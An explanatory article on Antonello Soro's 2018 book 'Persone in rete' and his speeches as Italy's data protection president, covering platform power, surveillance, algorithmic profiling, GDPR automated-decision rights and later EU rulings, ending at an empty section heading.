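# Antonello Soro's "Persone in rete. I dati tra poteri e diritti" (2018)

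## What is the book, and who is its author?

*Persone in rete. I dati tra poteri e diritti* ("People on the network. Data between powers and rights") is a 2018 book on personal data by Antonello Soro, an Italian politician who was then president of Italy's independent data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali. Fazi, a Rome publisher, released it. Italians use the short form "Garante" ("guarantor") for both the authority and its president, so newspapers of the period often call Soro himself the Garante.

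Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. They include names and tax numbers, as well as a phone's location or a list of visited websites if someone can connect it to an individual. The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 25 May 2018. It binds almost any company or public body that collects or uses such data, and national authorities like the Garante do most of the enforcement.

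European lawyers distinguish data protection from privacy in the older sense. Privacy keeps other people out of a person's home, letters and family life. Data protection gives a person some control over where information about them travels and who may use it, even when the information is no secret. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a separate article for each. The difference matters for a book about life online, because much of what a platform holds on its users is information they handed over themselves. (A platform here means a company whose online service connects many users and collects data about what they do there, as Facebook and Amazon do.)

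### Three books by one regulator

Open sources confirm little about *Persone in rete* beyond its title, publisher and year. The strongest evidence is Tullini's (2019) six-page review, *Recensione a Antonello Soro, Persone in rete*, in an Italian labour law journal, the *Giornale di diritto del lavoro e di relazioni industriali*. Open sources do not confirm the month of publication, the length, the list of chapters, or whether the book has a preface or collaborators. No part of the text seems to be freely available online.

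Soro's speeches as president are publicly available and are the best guide to what he thought in the same years, but a given passage may not appear in the book. Some overlap is likely because Soro reused his own wording. In a January 2019 speech, he called data "fragments of freedom" that people give away carelessly and out of habit (Soro, 2019). His next book contains nearly the same sentence, which Fabozzi (2019) highlighted in *La pigrizia dei sorvegliati* for readers of the newspaper *il manifesto*. It is a reasonable guess that Soro worked the same way in 2018.

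*Persone in rete* came out between two other books that Soro published while in office, and the three are easy to mix up. Codice Edizioni published the first, *Liberi e connessi* ("Free and connected", 192 pages), in 2016. According to Dalla Libera (2017), in *A. Soro, Liberi e connessi*, it surveys the uses and risks of personal data in fields as varied as counter-terrorism, tax enforcement and cyberbullying. Baldini e Castoldi published the third, *Democrazia e potere dei dati* ("Democracy and the power of data", 190 pages), in 2019. It examines the effect of digital technology on democracy, from predictive algorithms in finance to the spyware that investigators install on phones.

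Soro wrote the 2019 book with the collaboration of Federica Resta, and Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister, wrote the preface. Nothing connects either of them to the 2018 book.

### From parliament to the Garante

Soro came to data protection late, after a career in politics. He had worked as a dermatologist. He was mayor of Nuoro, in Sardinia, from 1979 to 1980, and then a member of the Sardinian regional council. From the mid-1990s until 2012 he sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. He began as a Christian Democrat. After that party broke up, he joined two of its centrist successors in turn and then the centre-left Democratic Party, whose deputies he led from 2007 to 2009.

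Soro's official curriculum vitae, *Antonello Soro* (2015), lists committee work on foreign affairs, social policy and European policy. It also lists his help in drafting a bill on ethical rules for journalists, which was meant to protect data from wiretaps. That bill is the part of his parliamentary record closest to his next job, in data protection.

In June 2012 parliament elected Soro to the four-member board of the Garante for a seven-year term, and in July the other members chose him as president. Article 153 of Italy's Privacy Code called for independent people with recognised expertise in law or computing. The news site Blitz Quotidiano counted only two on the board, a professor of constitutional law and a magistrate who ran the justice ministry's legislative office. The third member was a journalist. The site considered Soro, a doctor, out of place in the group, all the more so because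 he was already a favourite for the presidency.

The objection had some merit in 2012 but less by 2018, when Soro had run the authority for six years and had steered it through the largest change in its governing law since its creation. Dalla Libera, writing about the 2016 book, traces Soro's thinking to the "privileged observatory" of the office, and the same presumably holds for *Persone in rete*. But Soro was also writing about rules he enforced and an institution he led, so a reader should not expect the distance of an outside scholar.

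Soro's term was due to end on 19 June 2019, according to a May 2019 Blitz Quotidiano article, *Antonello Soro, l'elogio del Garante nell'era della "algocrazia"*. On 7 May, Soro (2019), in *Relazione annuale 2018*, presented the authority's annual report at the Chamber of Deputies as the last of his term. The next day, Razzante (2019), in *Gogna mediatica-giudiziaria*, treated it as a review of the seven years since 2012.

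It turned out not to be the last, because parliament kept putting off the vote to elect a new board. Manancourt (2020), in *"Data Privacy". Intervista ad Antonello Soro*, explained the procedure to Politico's readers. Each chamber picks two members, and the four then choose a president from among themselves, with the post going to the oldest in a tie. Shifting numbers in parliament moved the handover from June 2019 to December, and then to 18 February 2020, a date that Manancourt already doubted. By June the board was in its fourth extension, according to Vita, in *Privacy, parla Antonello Soro*.

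That month Soro (2020), in *Protezione dati, emergenza, democrazia*, blamed first a government crisis and then the pandemic. He also complained that Parliament had extended the board's term for only short periods at a time, and that for much of the extension the board could handle only ordinary business. Lawmakers had lifted that limit shortly before he spoke. Pasquale Stanzione, a former law professor whom Manancourt had named as one of two frontrunners, took over as president later in 2020.

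### What the Garante can do

The GDPR gives every national authority the same basic powers. The Garante can demand information, carry out inspections, order an organisation to change how it uses data or stop using it, and impose fines. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority also advises parliament and the government on draft laws that affect personal data.

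Soro used the power to fine more than most of his European colleagues. Manancourt counted him among a handful of regulators who had imposed fines in the millions under the GDPR, and named the telecoms company TIM and the energy company ENI as recent targets. Soro told parliament in June 2020 that two of the year's largest fines, of more than €27 million and more than €11 million, were for aggressive telemarketing. He thought such calls were often a sign that a company had been careless with its customer records in other ways too, which made the records easy for criminals to exploit. He told Manancourt that fines are "never desirable" but that there is often no alternative.

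Some cases brought the authority into conflict with politicians. In 2019 it fined Rousseau, the online platform of the Five Star Movement, which was then in government. Luigi Di Maio, the movement's leader and deputy prime minister, reacted angrily. Blitz Quotidiano suspected that the long applause after Soro's speech that May was partly an answer to Di Maio.

Much of the Garante's work attracts less attention. Organisations that lose control of personal data must notify the authority, which received 1,443 notifications from public and private bodies in 2019. These involved stolen passwords, break-ins to email accounts and data lost to ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the owner pays. During the pandemic the authority issued guidelines and answers to common questions about remote teaching and remote work. It also advised the government on contact tracing, and Soro argued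 that the system should trace contacts, not people.

Judging by his 2020 speech, Soro was proudest of the exchange with parliament and ministers over draft rules. He called it a "virtuous circle" and credited it with better safeguards in the laws on electronic health records and on the citizens' income, a benefit for poor households. In the same speech he rejected the charge, which he called a constant of Italian public debate, that data protection hinders public administration, criminal investigations and the fight against tax evasion.

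At the Garante, Soro could fine an Italian phone company on his own authority, but he needed other countries' regulators to act against most of the global platforms. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" mechanism, the authority of the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border investigations. For Facebook and Google, that country is Ireland. Soro told Manancourt that the mechanism was "highly controversial and difficult to implement", and that the GDPR's procedures were often too slow for the pace of life online. He also saw a benefit in the mechanism, since people can still complain to the authority nearest to them while the regulators coordinate among themselves. When concerns arose about TikTok and its young users, he called for a European task force to examine the app.

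The data protection authority has kept the same basic structure since Soro left, but its caseload has changed with technology. Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026) lists AI companions, deepfakes and AI in schools among the authority's newer concerns, alongside familiar ones such as telemarketing, workers' rights and health data.

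### The setting in 2018

Two events that spring put personal data in the news. One was the GDPR taking effect at the end of May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it in 2016. During those two years, Soro (2017) looked back on twenty years of Italian data protection law in *Persona, diritti fondamentali, innovazione* and called the moment the most intense phase of reform in the field. Under the GDPR, companies and public offices had new duties, people had stronger rights over their data, including some protection against purely automated decisions, and the Garante could impose much larger fines.

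The other event was the Cambridge Analytica affair, which broke in March, when Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the political consultancy, told the press how it had obtained and used data from Facebook. Faini (2019), in *Diritto all'esistenza digitale*, explains how this happened. A researcher, Aleksandr Kogan, built an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" that offered users a kind of personality test. They had to log in with their Facebook accounts, which let the app use their activity there to build psychological profiles and predict how they would behave. Kogan's stated purpose was research, but Cambridge Analytica got the data through an agreement with him and used them for political campaigning. The app had also gathered data about the users' Facebook friends, who had not taken the test or given their consent.

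Faini writes that Cambridge Analytica used the data to influence both the Brexit referendum and the 2016 presidential election in the United States. But Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that, apart from some early enquiries, the company had played no part in the referendum campaign. It did work for American campaigns, but nobody has shown that its profiles changed many votes. Even without a proven effect on elections, the affair was serious for a data protection authority, because information that people had given for one purpose had passed to a company they had never heard of, which used it for a different one.

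The scandal also changed who the public worried about. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, had revealed mass surveillance by the United States and its allies, with help from technology companies. In 2018 the main actor was a private firm, and the data came from an ordinary social network. Garzonio (2019) credits the scandal with renewing attention to the risks of automated processing of personal data, and asks whether the GDPR's tools against profiling would work when they conflicted with the interests of the big internet companies. On 12 March 2018, days before the story broke, Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, had already warned that a few dominant platforms now controlled which ideas and opinions people saw and shared, and that legal rules would be needed to contain them.

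## Why does Soro say that personal data give power?

The subtitle of *Persone in rete* places data "between powers and rights". The text of the book is not freely available online, so this section takes the steps of the argument from Soro's speeches. Three years before the book, Soro (2015) told an audience of senior state officials in *Relazione 2014* that the data economy "redraws a global geography of power".

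Soro's argument starts from the idea that data are "the digital projection of our persons", as he put it in his speech *Big data e privacy. La nuova geografia dei poteri* on 30 January 2017. Purchases, movements, messages and friendships all leave records, which together begin to stand in for the person who left them. Whoever holds these records can learn about that person without meeting them, and can then decide what to show, offer or refuse them. In *Privacy digitale e protezione dei dati personali tra persona e mercato*, his October 2017 speech on twenty years of Italian data protection law, Soro drew the legal conclusion that if life online is as real as life offline, protecting the data means protecting the person.

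A projection can also be wrong. Soro said in October that data give a fair picture of someone only if they can be put back together in all their complexity, and in January he asked what protects people from faulty classifications and incomplete information. So the power he describes does not depend on the holder being right about the person. A lender who turns someone down because of their record has the same power over them whether or not the record is accurate.

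### What companies can do with the data

According to Soro, companies that hold consumers' profiles can match their products to people's tastes and also steer what people choose. People still choose, but from a selection that somebody else has made. In January 2017 Soro listed decisions that may depend on what an algorithm has shown someone: a book, a trip, a clinic, an investment, a new employee, a political opinion, even whether to trust a person they have just met.

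Size matters because only those with a great deal of data can do the most sophisticated analysis. Soro called the result a "new hierarchy of powers". He said that very few companies controlled web search, the main operating systems, the app stores and the cloud services that their competitors had to rent. In *Proteggere i dati per governare la complessità*, his annual speech from the same year as the book, Soro (2018) blamed governments for part of this. They had underestimated the risks for years while the platforms wrote their own rules and bought up other firms. He said the platforms could steer the behaviour of several billion people, affecting their general view of society and culture as well as their shopping.

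Soro offered little evidence for influence on that scale. In the same speech he quoted the former head of Cambridge Analytica, who had boasted of holding four to five thousand data points on every American adult, but this was a salesman's claim about the size of a database. The argument is stronger for decisions that companies plainly make about people, such as which posts to remove or which search results to hide.

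Those decisions worried Soro because they resembled the work of public authorities. Large platforms were removing hate speech and ruling on requests to delist old search results, and Google was planning to show deterrent material to people at risk of radicalisation. He welcomed the companies' sense of responsibility, but he also thought their power existed alongside the state's and almost overwhelmed it. Their power was also less visible than the state's and not accountable to any electorate. By October he was warning against a "convenient and naive" delegation of public functions to algorithms.

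One of Soro's examples fits badly with his argument that personal data give power. In 2016 Apple refused to help American investigators break into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Soro saw the dispute as a show of the company's strength and described its defence of customers' privacy as only "apparent". But Apple said that it could not read the locked phone and should not have to write software to open it. Its power in this case came from designing the device, and it used that power to resist the kind of state access that Soro criticised elsewhere.

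### Governments and security

In the January 2017 speech, Soro added that governments, faced with crime and terrorism, were monitoring online activity on an ever larger scale. He thought that this monitoring and companies' collection of personal data together amounted to "real surveillance", which affected both people's behaviour and democracy.

The two are connected because a state does not need to compile files that a company already has. Fabozzi, reviewing Soro's 2019 book, gave the example of American judges who order Amazon to hand over recordings from voice assistants in murder cases. Italy's law on telecoms records is a larger example. Soro's May 2019 speech, *L’universo dei dati e la libertà della persona*, criticised the rule that let phone and internet traffic data be kept for six years for everyone, without distinction. Such data show who contacted whom and when, but not what they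 said. He called the rule unique in Europe and a short-sighted challenge to the principle of proportionality, under which a limit on a right must go no further than its purpose requires.

Soro argued that surveillance does harm even before any official opens a file. In October 2017 he cited the German constitutional court's view that people's freedom is already limited when they know they are being watched. He also drew on Michel Foucault's account of the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Soro feared that a state governed by law could gradually become a "state of prevention", which treats everyone as a possible suspect.

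Soro accepted intelligence work but wanted agencies to collect data selectively, and he noted that huge stores of data also give hackers more to attack. In *Relazione 2016*, he went further and argued that privacy makes counter-terrorism more effective because investigators then concentrate on better targets. That may often be true, but it is a convenient claim for a privacy regulator, and he gave no figures for it. Investigators sometimes need old records of a person nobody suspected at the time, and selective collection would not have kept those records. A defender of privacy can accept that drawback, but Soro tended to argue as if there were none.

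### China as a warning

In *Giornata europea della protezione dei dati personali 2019*, Soro (2019) used China to show what happens when companies' data and state control merge. He described a near "osmosis" between the big Chinese internet providers and the government, which could demand anyone's personal data from them on generic security grounds. He cited facial recognition in workplaces and public spaces, and a screen in one region that displayed the identities of suspects and people who had not paid their debts. Some employers, he said, put sensors in workers' helmets to infer their emotional state.

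His main example was the social credit system, which he compared to a loyalty programme. According to Soro, citizens received a score based on their shopping, the people they associated with and what they posted online, and the scheme would become compulsory in 2020. A high score made services easier to get, while a low one could exclude a person from credit, insurance, some professions and even welfare. In his May speech he returned to this "life by points", mentioned exclusion from certain schools, and said it risked "a new digital totalitarianism".

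That picture was common in Europe at the time, but it was partly wrong. China did not introduce a compulsory national score for citizens in 2020. Some cities tried points systems, and private companies ran voluntary schemes, but the national system consists largely of blacklists and records on businesses. The best-known blacklist covers people who fail to obey court judgments, often over debts, and can stop them buying plane or high-speed train tickets. China also adopted a data protection law in 2021, though it restrains companies far more than the state.

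The correction weakens Soro's example more than his argument, because a blacklist that bars debtors from trains still uses records to control people, and Chinese authorities do have wide access to data that companies hold. Soro said that such a system was the product of a regime foreign to liberal culture, but he worried that democracies had felt some of the same temptation after terrorist attacks. He credited European courts with largely containing it.

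### A right or a property?

In October 2017 Soro said that people give up their data for nothing, "in ignorance of their value", while digital companies earn unimaginable sums. He wanted the law to limit what the stronger side could ask for, rather than have people paid for their data, which would be an obvious remedy if data are so valuable.

In May 2019, Soro discussed a proposed "data dividend" that would give internet users a share of the wealth that technology companies make from their data. He accepted that the proposal aimed to correct a real imbalance, but objected that it still turned personal data into money. If data are a projection of the person, someone who sells them sells some control over their own life, and the people with the least money will be the first to sell. He spoke of a new digital underclass, a "Fifth Estate" of people willing to trade freedom for services that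 only seem free.

There is also a public reason for treating data protection as a right. Soro argued in October 2017 that privacy gives citizens room to think independently and critically, and that democracy needs citizens who think this way. Surveillance threatens that room, as does profiling that sorts people by their habits and needs. One person's decision to sell their data can therefore harm other people. Soro did not develop this point, but the Cambridge Analytica affair illustrates it well, because friends of Facebook users lost control of their data through someone else's choice.

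Soro found legal support in Article 41 of the Italian constitution, which protects private enterprise but forbids it to harm human dignity. He also pointed to the *Costeja* judgment of 2014, in which the EU's Court of Justice let a Spanish man have Google remove links to old notices about his debts. Soro thought the judgment put a fundamental right ahead of a company's profit. In his view, data protection had already redistributed some of the power that comes from information. Writing later on Blitz Quotidiano, Vincenzo Vita called for public ownership of data, which would instead redistribute that power by changing who owns the data.

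In May 2019 Soro described data as both an economic resource and the object of a fundamental right, and he wanted competition and consumer law to help protect people. People who can take their data to a rival service are harder to lock in, and regulators could treat an evasive privacy notice as an unfair commercial practice. This leaves some tension in his position, because consumer law applies here largely by treating data as something close to a price. The same tension appears in a directive on digital services that the EU adopted later that month. According to its preamble, personal data are not a commodity, but the directive gives contractual remedies to consumers who "pay" with them.

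### Can people freely agree?

The argument is weakest on consent. The GDPR lets a company use personal data if the person freely gives informed consent. A right that people can sign away with a click gives them little protection, but a law that never let them agree to this use would treat them like children.

In October 2017 Soro said that informed consent had lost much of its function because data now pass along an endless chain and nobody can foresee every use. His answer was data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards into a system from the start. He repeated it in his 2019 book, and Fabozzi objected that this might give platforms even more power, since they do the designing. The objection is fair unless a regulator can inspect the design and order changes.

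Design helps people who don't understand what they are agreeing to more than it helps people who are under pressure to agree. Someone may understand exactly what a company will do with their data and still agree, because all their friends use the service and leaving would cut them off. Soro recognised that people hand over data for services that are "often essential", but in the 2017 and 2019 speeches he did not explain when such pressure makes consent invalid.

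A dispute that began five years after the book has tested this point. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used data for personalised advertising. It held that a company's dominance does not by itself make consent invalid but is an important factor in deciding whether it is valid. Users must be able to refuse data uses that are not necessary for the service and still keep using it. The court added that the company could offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

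Meta acted on the remark about a fee in November 2023, when it began requiring European users to either accept personalised advertising or pay for a version without adverts, at €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes the Garante and its counterparts from other countries, concluded that large platforms offering only those two options would not obtain valid consent in most cases. The board reasoned, much as Soro did, that personal data are not a tradeable commodity and that people should not have to pay to enjoy a fundamental right.

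The European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms, rather than under the GDPR, although the newer law uses the GDPR's definition of consent. The Commission found that Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data or let users freely consent to having their data combined across its services. The decision covered the period from March 2024 until November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised adverts. Meta said it would appeal. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would give EU users a new choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation.

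On the whole, the case supports Soro. The Commission found that users could not refuse freely if they had to pay a fee to do so, and the remedy was a change to the service itself, which is what he had asked of design. The case also shows that his distinction between a right and a commodity is less firm in law than in his speeches. The Court of Justice allowed for a fee in some circumstances, and many European newspapers, including Italian ones, ask readers to accept tracking or subscribe. Meta argues that personalised advertising pays for a service that costs users nothing. If most people chose the less personalised version, a platform might earn much less from them, and Soro does not explain in his speeches of 2017 and 2019 who should then cover the cost.

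## What does Soro say about algorithms and profiling?

Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or how they might vote. Soro returned to it repeatedly in speeches between 2017 and 2019 because it turns stored data into power over people. An algorithm, which is a set of instructions for getting from inputs to a result, produces the evaluation or prediction. In the systems that worried him most, the computer itself derives many of those instructions from patterns in past data, a technique called machine learning.

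### From traces to decisions

Profiling starts with records of what people do. A lender may know an applicant's income and past debts, and may also collect data on their shopping or their phone. It also needs records of earlier borrowers whose loans have ended, to know who repaid. A model finds the traits that were more common among those who defaulted and uses them to estimate how likely each new applicant is to default. The lender sorts applicants by that estimate, then refuses some of them or charges them more.

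In May 2019, Soro distinguished the "transactional" identity that companies build from a person's purchases from the "predictive" one, which anticipates the person's behaviour and choices. Advertisers predict clicks much as lenders predict defaults, and political parties predict which message will move a voter. In January 2017, Soro described campaigns that monitored the web for popular topics, mapped people's needs and social ties, and wrote different content for different types of user. He thought these methods upset the traditional rules of politics far more than fake news did.

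Platforms also use profiles to determine what people see. In his annual speech of 10 July 2018, Soro said that people experience only the part of the web that algorithms select for them, to keep them online and earn more from them. He called the phrase "Internet of Me" an oxymoron, because the internet should be everything outside a person but instead becomes the part of the world that confirms their ideas. A year later he blamed the same selection for political extremism. He cited no evidence, and researchers still dispute how much extremism is due to algorithms.

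Soro was more specific about credit in a speech to the Italian Banking Association on 10 May 2018, which Blitz Quotidiano printed in full in *Fintech, protezione dati personali e blockchain*. He accepted that large datasets can give a more accurate estimate of risk, but said they can also make loans more expensive or harder to get for people who spend little time online, because lenders know less about them. A correlation may not reflect a cause, so a model can penalise someone for a trait that has nothing to do with repaying. Once people know that a score matters, some will pay a firm to polish their online reputation or tamper with their own data.

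He also criticised online marketplaces that rate borrowers for investors without taking on any of the risk. This is a good point about incentives, because a bank that lends its own money loses when it rates a borrower too generously, while a marketplace may already have earned its commission.

### "Human opinions" in mathematical form

In the July 2018 speech, Soro called algorithms human opinions in mathematical form. He said they reflect their designers' preconceptions and are not neutral calculations. His wording is close to that of the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who described models as "opinions embedded in mathematics" in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*.

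Designers make choices that a calculation cannot make for them. Someone at a lender, for example, has to decide whether a late payment counts as a default, which data to use and how much risk is too much. But a model can be biased even if none of its designers share the bias. Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for ranking job applicants after the tool learned from years of mostly male CVs to mark down those containing the word "women's".

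Soro partly allowed for this. In the same speech he said that an algorithm's "intelligence" depends on the accuracy of its data, and that misclassified medical cases could lead to a fatal misdiagnosis. In May 2019 he warned that biased software could multiply old discrimination based on gender, ethnicity and class, and he mentioned programs that assess embryos or predict whether hospital patients will survive.

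The source of the bias affects the remedy. A designer can drop a bad assumption once someone points it out, but finding bias that comes from old records usually requires comparing results across groups. A lender can check whether its model is unfair to an ethnic minority only if it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to that minority. Data protection law normally discourages companies from holding such information. The EU has since tried to resolve this conflict, and Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* tracks the relevant change to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

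Soro's second worry was that people would no longer be involved in decisions. In January 2017 he described human intervention becoming more marginal until it disappeared. In his speech for European Data Protection Day in January 2019, he said AI's capacity to teach itself "tends to marginalise" the human contribution in many circumstances. By May 2019 he was also worried about courts, because some countries had begun to use algorithms for decisions about guilt and liberty.

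Soro conceded that machines can reduce errors and the misuse of discretion. This is a large concession, because human loan officers and judges have prejudices too and may predict less accurately than a model. His better argument was that machines cannot provide the participation, transparency and access on which democracy depends. A person can argue with an official, who has to give some sort of answer, and this is valuable even if the official is no more accurate than the software.

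In the January 2019 speech, Soro also said that the internet risked recreating the inequalities of power it was supposed to free people from. Profiling is a clear case, because the company sees the person's data and score, while the person often does not know that a score exists. Soro added that governments also profile people, citing Singapore, which has a data protection law but lets the state monitor social media posts with software that estimates the writer's mood or opinions.

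Profiling uses what people did before to predict what they are likely to do. Soro's most original objection, which he made in May 2019, was that a person judged by a recorded past and a predicted future could lose "the right to the present". He had in mind services that rate people's reputations, which companies had repeatedly tried to launch in Italy. In 2016 the Garante blocked one of them, Mevaluate, and the dispute went on in the courts for years.

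### Algorithms at work

Tullini's review appeared in a labour law journal, so *Persone in rete* probably discusses work, as Soro certainly did in his speeches. In July 2018 he said that workers becoming like robots was a greater danger than machines taking their jobs. His example was the riders who deliver meals for online platforms. They take orders from an algorithm and have no human employer with whom to assert their rights.

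Older technology could have similar effects. The Garante banned a system that managed queues in post offices because its monitoring console let more than 12,000 people follow counter staff continuously and extract reports on individuals. This monitoring went far beyond the system's legitimate purpose.

In May 2019, Soro pointed out that data protection law covers riders whatever their contract says, because it applies whenever a company uses their data. Most labour protections apply only to employees, and platforms often deny that riders are employees.

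The Garante acted on this after Soro left, fining two delivery companies, Foodinho and Deliveroo, about €2.5 million each in 2021. Nardocci (2021), in *Il Garante della privacy, l'algoritmo e la profilazione*, reports that the authority found platforms making decisions from profiled data with no human supervision to prevent discriminatory uses of their rating systems. They had also failed to explain how their algorithms worked. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, now requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. That protection, like Soro's argument, applies whether or not the worker is an employee.

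### What happens to people the model gets wrong?

In an invented example that does not come from Soro, a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 300 would default. The lender's model flags 240 of those 300, but also 970 of the 9,700 who would repay.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

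Of the 1,210 people the model flags, 970, or about four in five, would have repaid, even though it catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags only 10% of reliable borrowers. This happens because there are so many more reliable borrowers that 10% of them is more people than 80% of the defaulters.

The lender may still profit from refusing everyone the model flags. The default rate among the remaining applicants would fall from 3% to 0.7%. The lender would avoid 240 bad loans and give up 970 good ones, so it would come out ahead if a default costs it more than about four times what it earns on a good loan. This is often true, because a lender can lose most of the sum it lent but earns only the interest. So it may have little commercial reason to reconsider the 970 applicants who would have repaid, even though they are harmed by its mistakes.

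An explanation helps some loan applicants directly, because it may show that the lender has counted a stranger's debt as theirs. Others have correct data but resemble people who failed to repay, perhaps because they have changed jobs often. They need a human reviewer who can consider information the model did not have, such as a new permanent contract.

Review helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the model, but it also leads to more defaults, because no reviewer can tell for certain who will repay. If the reviewer cleared half of the 970 reliable people and a quarter of the 240 who would default, 485 more reliable people would get loans and the lender would have 60 more defaults.

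### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Palmerini, in *Algoritmi e decisioni automatizzate. Tutele esistenti e linee evolutive della regolazione*, treats this as a move from controlling the information a system receives towards protecting people from the decisions it produces.

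The exceptions are wide. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly agreed, and national or EU law can authorise others. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Soro said in July 2018 that the law required a human filter "at least as a last resort", which is accurate because in many cases a machine may make the initial decision.

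The word "solely" creates another difficulty, since a company could have an employee approve every result without reading it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's data protection regulators, addressed this in its *Linee guida sul processo decisionale automatizzato relativo alle persone fisiche* (2017, revised February 2018). Under these guidelines, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

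The EU's Court of Justice closed a larger gap on 7 December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and how scoring worked in general but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the bank would owe her one without knowing how the score was calculated. The case supports Soro's fear that people become marginal, because a bank employee can formally make a decision that a score has already determined.

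In a second ruling, on 27 February 2025, the court explained what companies must disclose under the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, for example that one more year in the same job would have avoided a flag, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

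Soro had called for transparency in general terms, and the two judgments make it something an applicant can use. A newer consumer credit directive goes further. From 20 November 2026, it entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person also took part.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could make the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a version from the Council, which represents national governments, that appeared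 to drop the change. The Council of the EU, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), announced its final negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported the next day that negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come. The 2018 wording remains in force.

### Safeguards before the decision

The rights in Article 22 help only people who know about a decision and have the energy to challenge it. Data protection by design, which Article 25 of the GDPR requires, is meant to prevent some of the harm. Soro explained in July 2018 that the GDPR had removed many of the advance checks regulators used to carry out. In exchange, organisations had to take more responsibility for their own systems.

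As a practical example, Soro cited the Garante's instruction to an online political platform to make its voting records anonymous after each vote. Discussing a proposed project to reuse patients' records for research in Lombardy, he said that AI experiments involving so many people required a careful assessment of the risks. A lender could apply the same idea by leaving out data it does not need and sending borderline cases to a person. It should also record why the model flagged each applicant so that it can explain the decision later.

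Article 25's weakness is that it binds the organisation using the data but only encourages software makers to help. A small lender may be unable to change a model it buys. A large platform can change its own, but this raises Fabozzi's worry about giving platforms more power.

The AI Act should fill part of the gap, because it places duties on the makers of high-risk systems as well as on those who use them. These systems include software for credit scoring and recruitment. Makers will have to check the quality of their data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for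 AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited certain kinds of social scoring and the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. In May 2019, Soro had warned against the "deterministic excesses" of predictive policing, although he also thought that investigators should be free to use new technology with care.

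## How did reviewers and the Italian press respond?

Only one published review of *Persone in rete* is easy to trace, a 2019 article in a labour law journal by Patrizia Tullini, a professor of labour law at the University of Bologna. Tullini already knew the subject, having edited a 2017 book on the remote monitoring of workers. The journal's publisher sells the review (pages 559 to 564), but the free catalogue entry has no abstract, so Tullini's opinion of the book is not openly available.

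No newspaper review of the book, interview about it or extract from it has been found from 2018 or 2019. Sardinian papers may well have covered it, since Soro had been mayor of Nuoro, but any coverage is hard to find now.

There is better evidence of a public presentation, in Perugia on 24 May 2019, the day before the GDPR's first anniversary. The programme, Università degli Studi di Perugia's *Persone in rete* (2019), used the book's title for a morning on the regulation's first year. It advertised a presentation of the book, but none of the four listed talks was about it. Soro's was on how society and data protection had changed during his seven years in office. The others covered personal and household uses of data, blockchain, and the difference between protecting people in substance and only on paper. Lawyers who attended earned four training credits, which suggests an audience of people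 who had to apply the GDPR in their work.

Soro had also debated the book's main theme a year earlier, on 1 June 2018, with Roberto Caso, a law professor at the University of Trento. Their subject was the "new geography of powers" in digital society, though the press release, Provincia autonoma di Trento's *Contro il super potere dei giganti della rete serve una coscienza universale* (2018), doesn't mention the book. Soro said the word "privacy" was misleading because it gave people too weak a sense of the danger. He said that tampering with poorly protected data in a public system could even kill someone.

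Caso asked why governments did not act against such a great concentration of information, and then whether states deserved all the blame. Caso thought the problem starts in schools, which teach young people about technologies but not about their consequences. Soro wanted people worldwide to recognize what data are worth and so demand protection. The two positions are compatible, but neither explains how awareness would help someone who already understands the risks and has no good alternative to a dominant service.

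### Can the law keep up?

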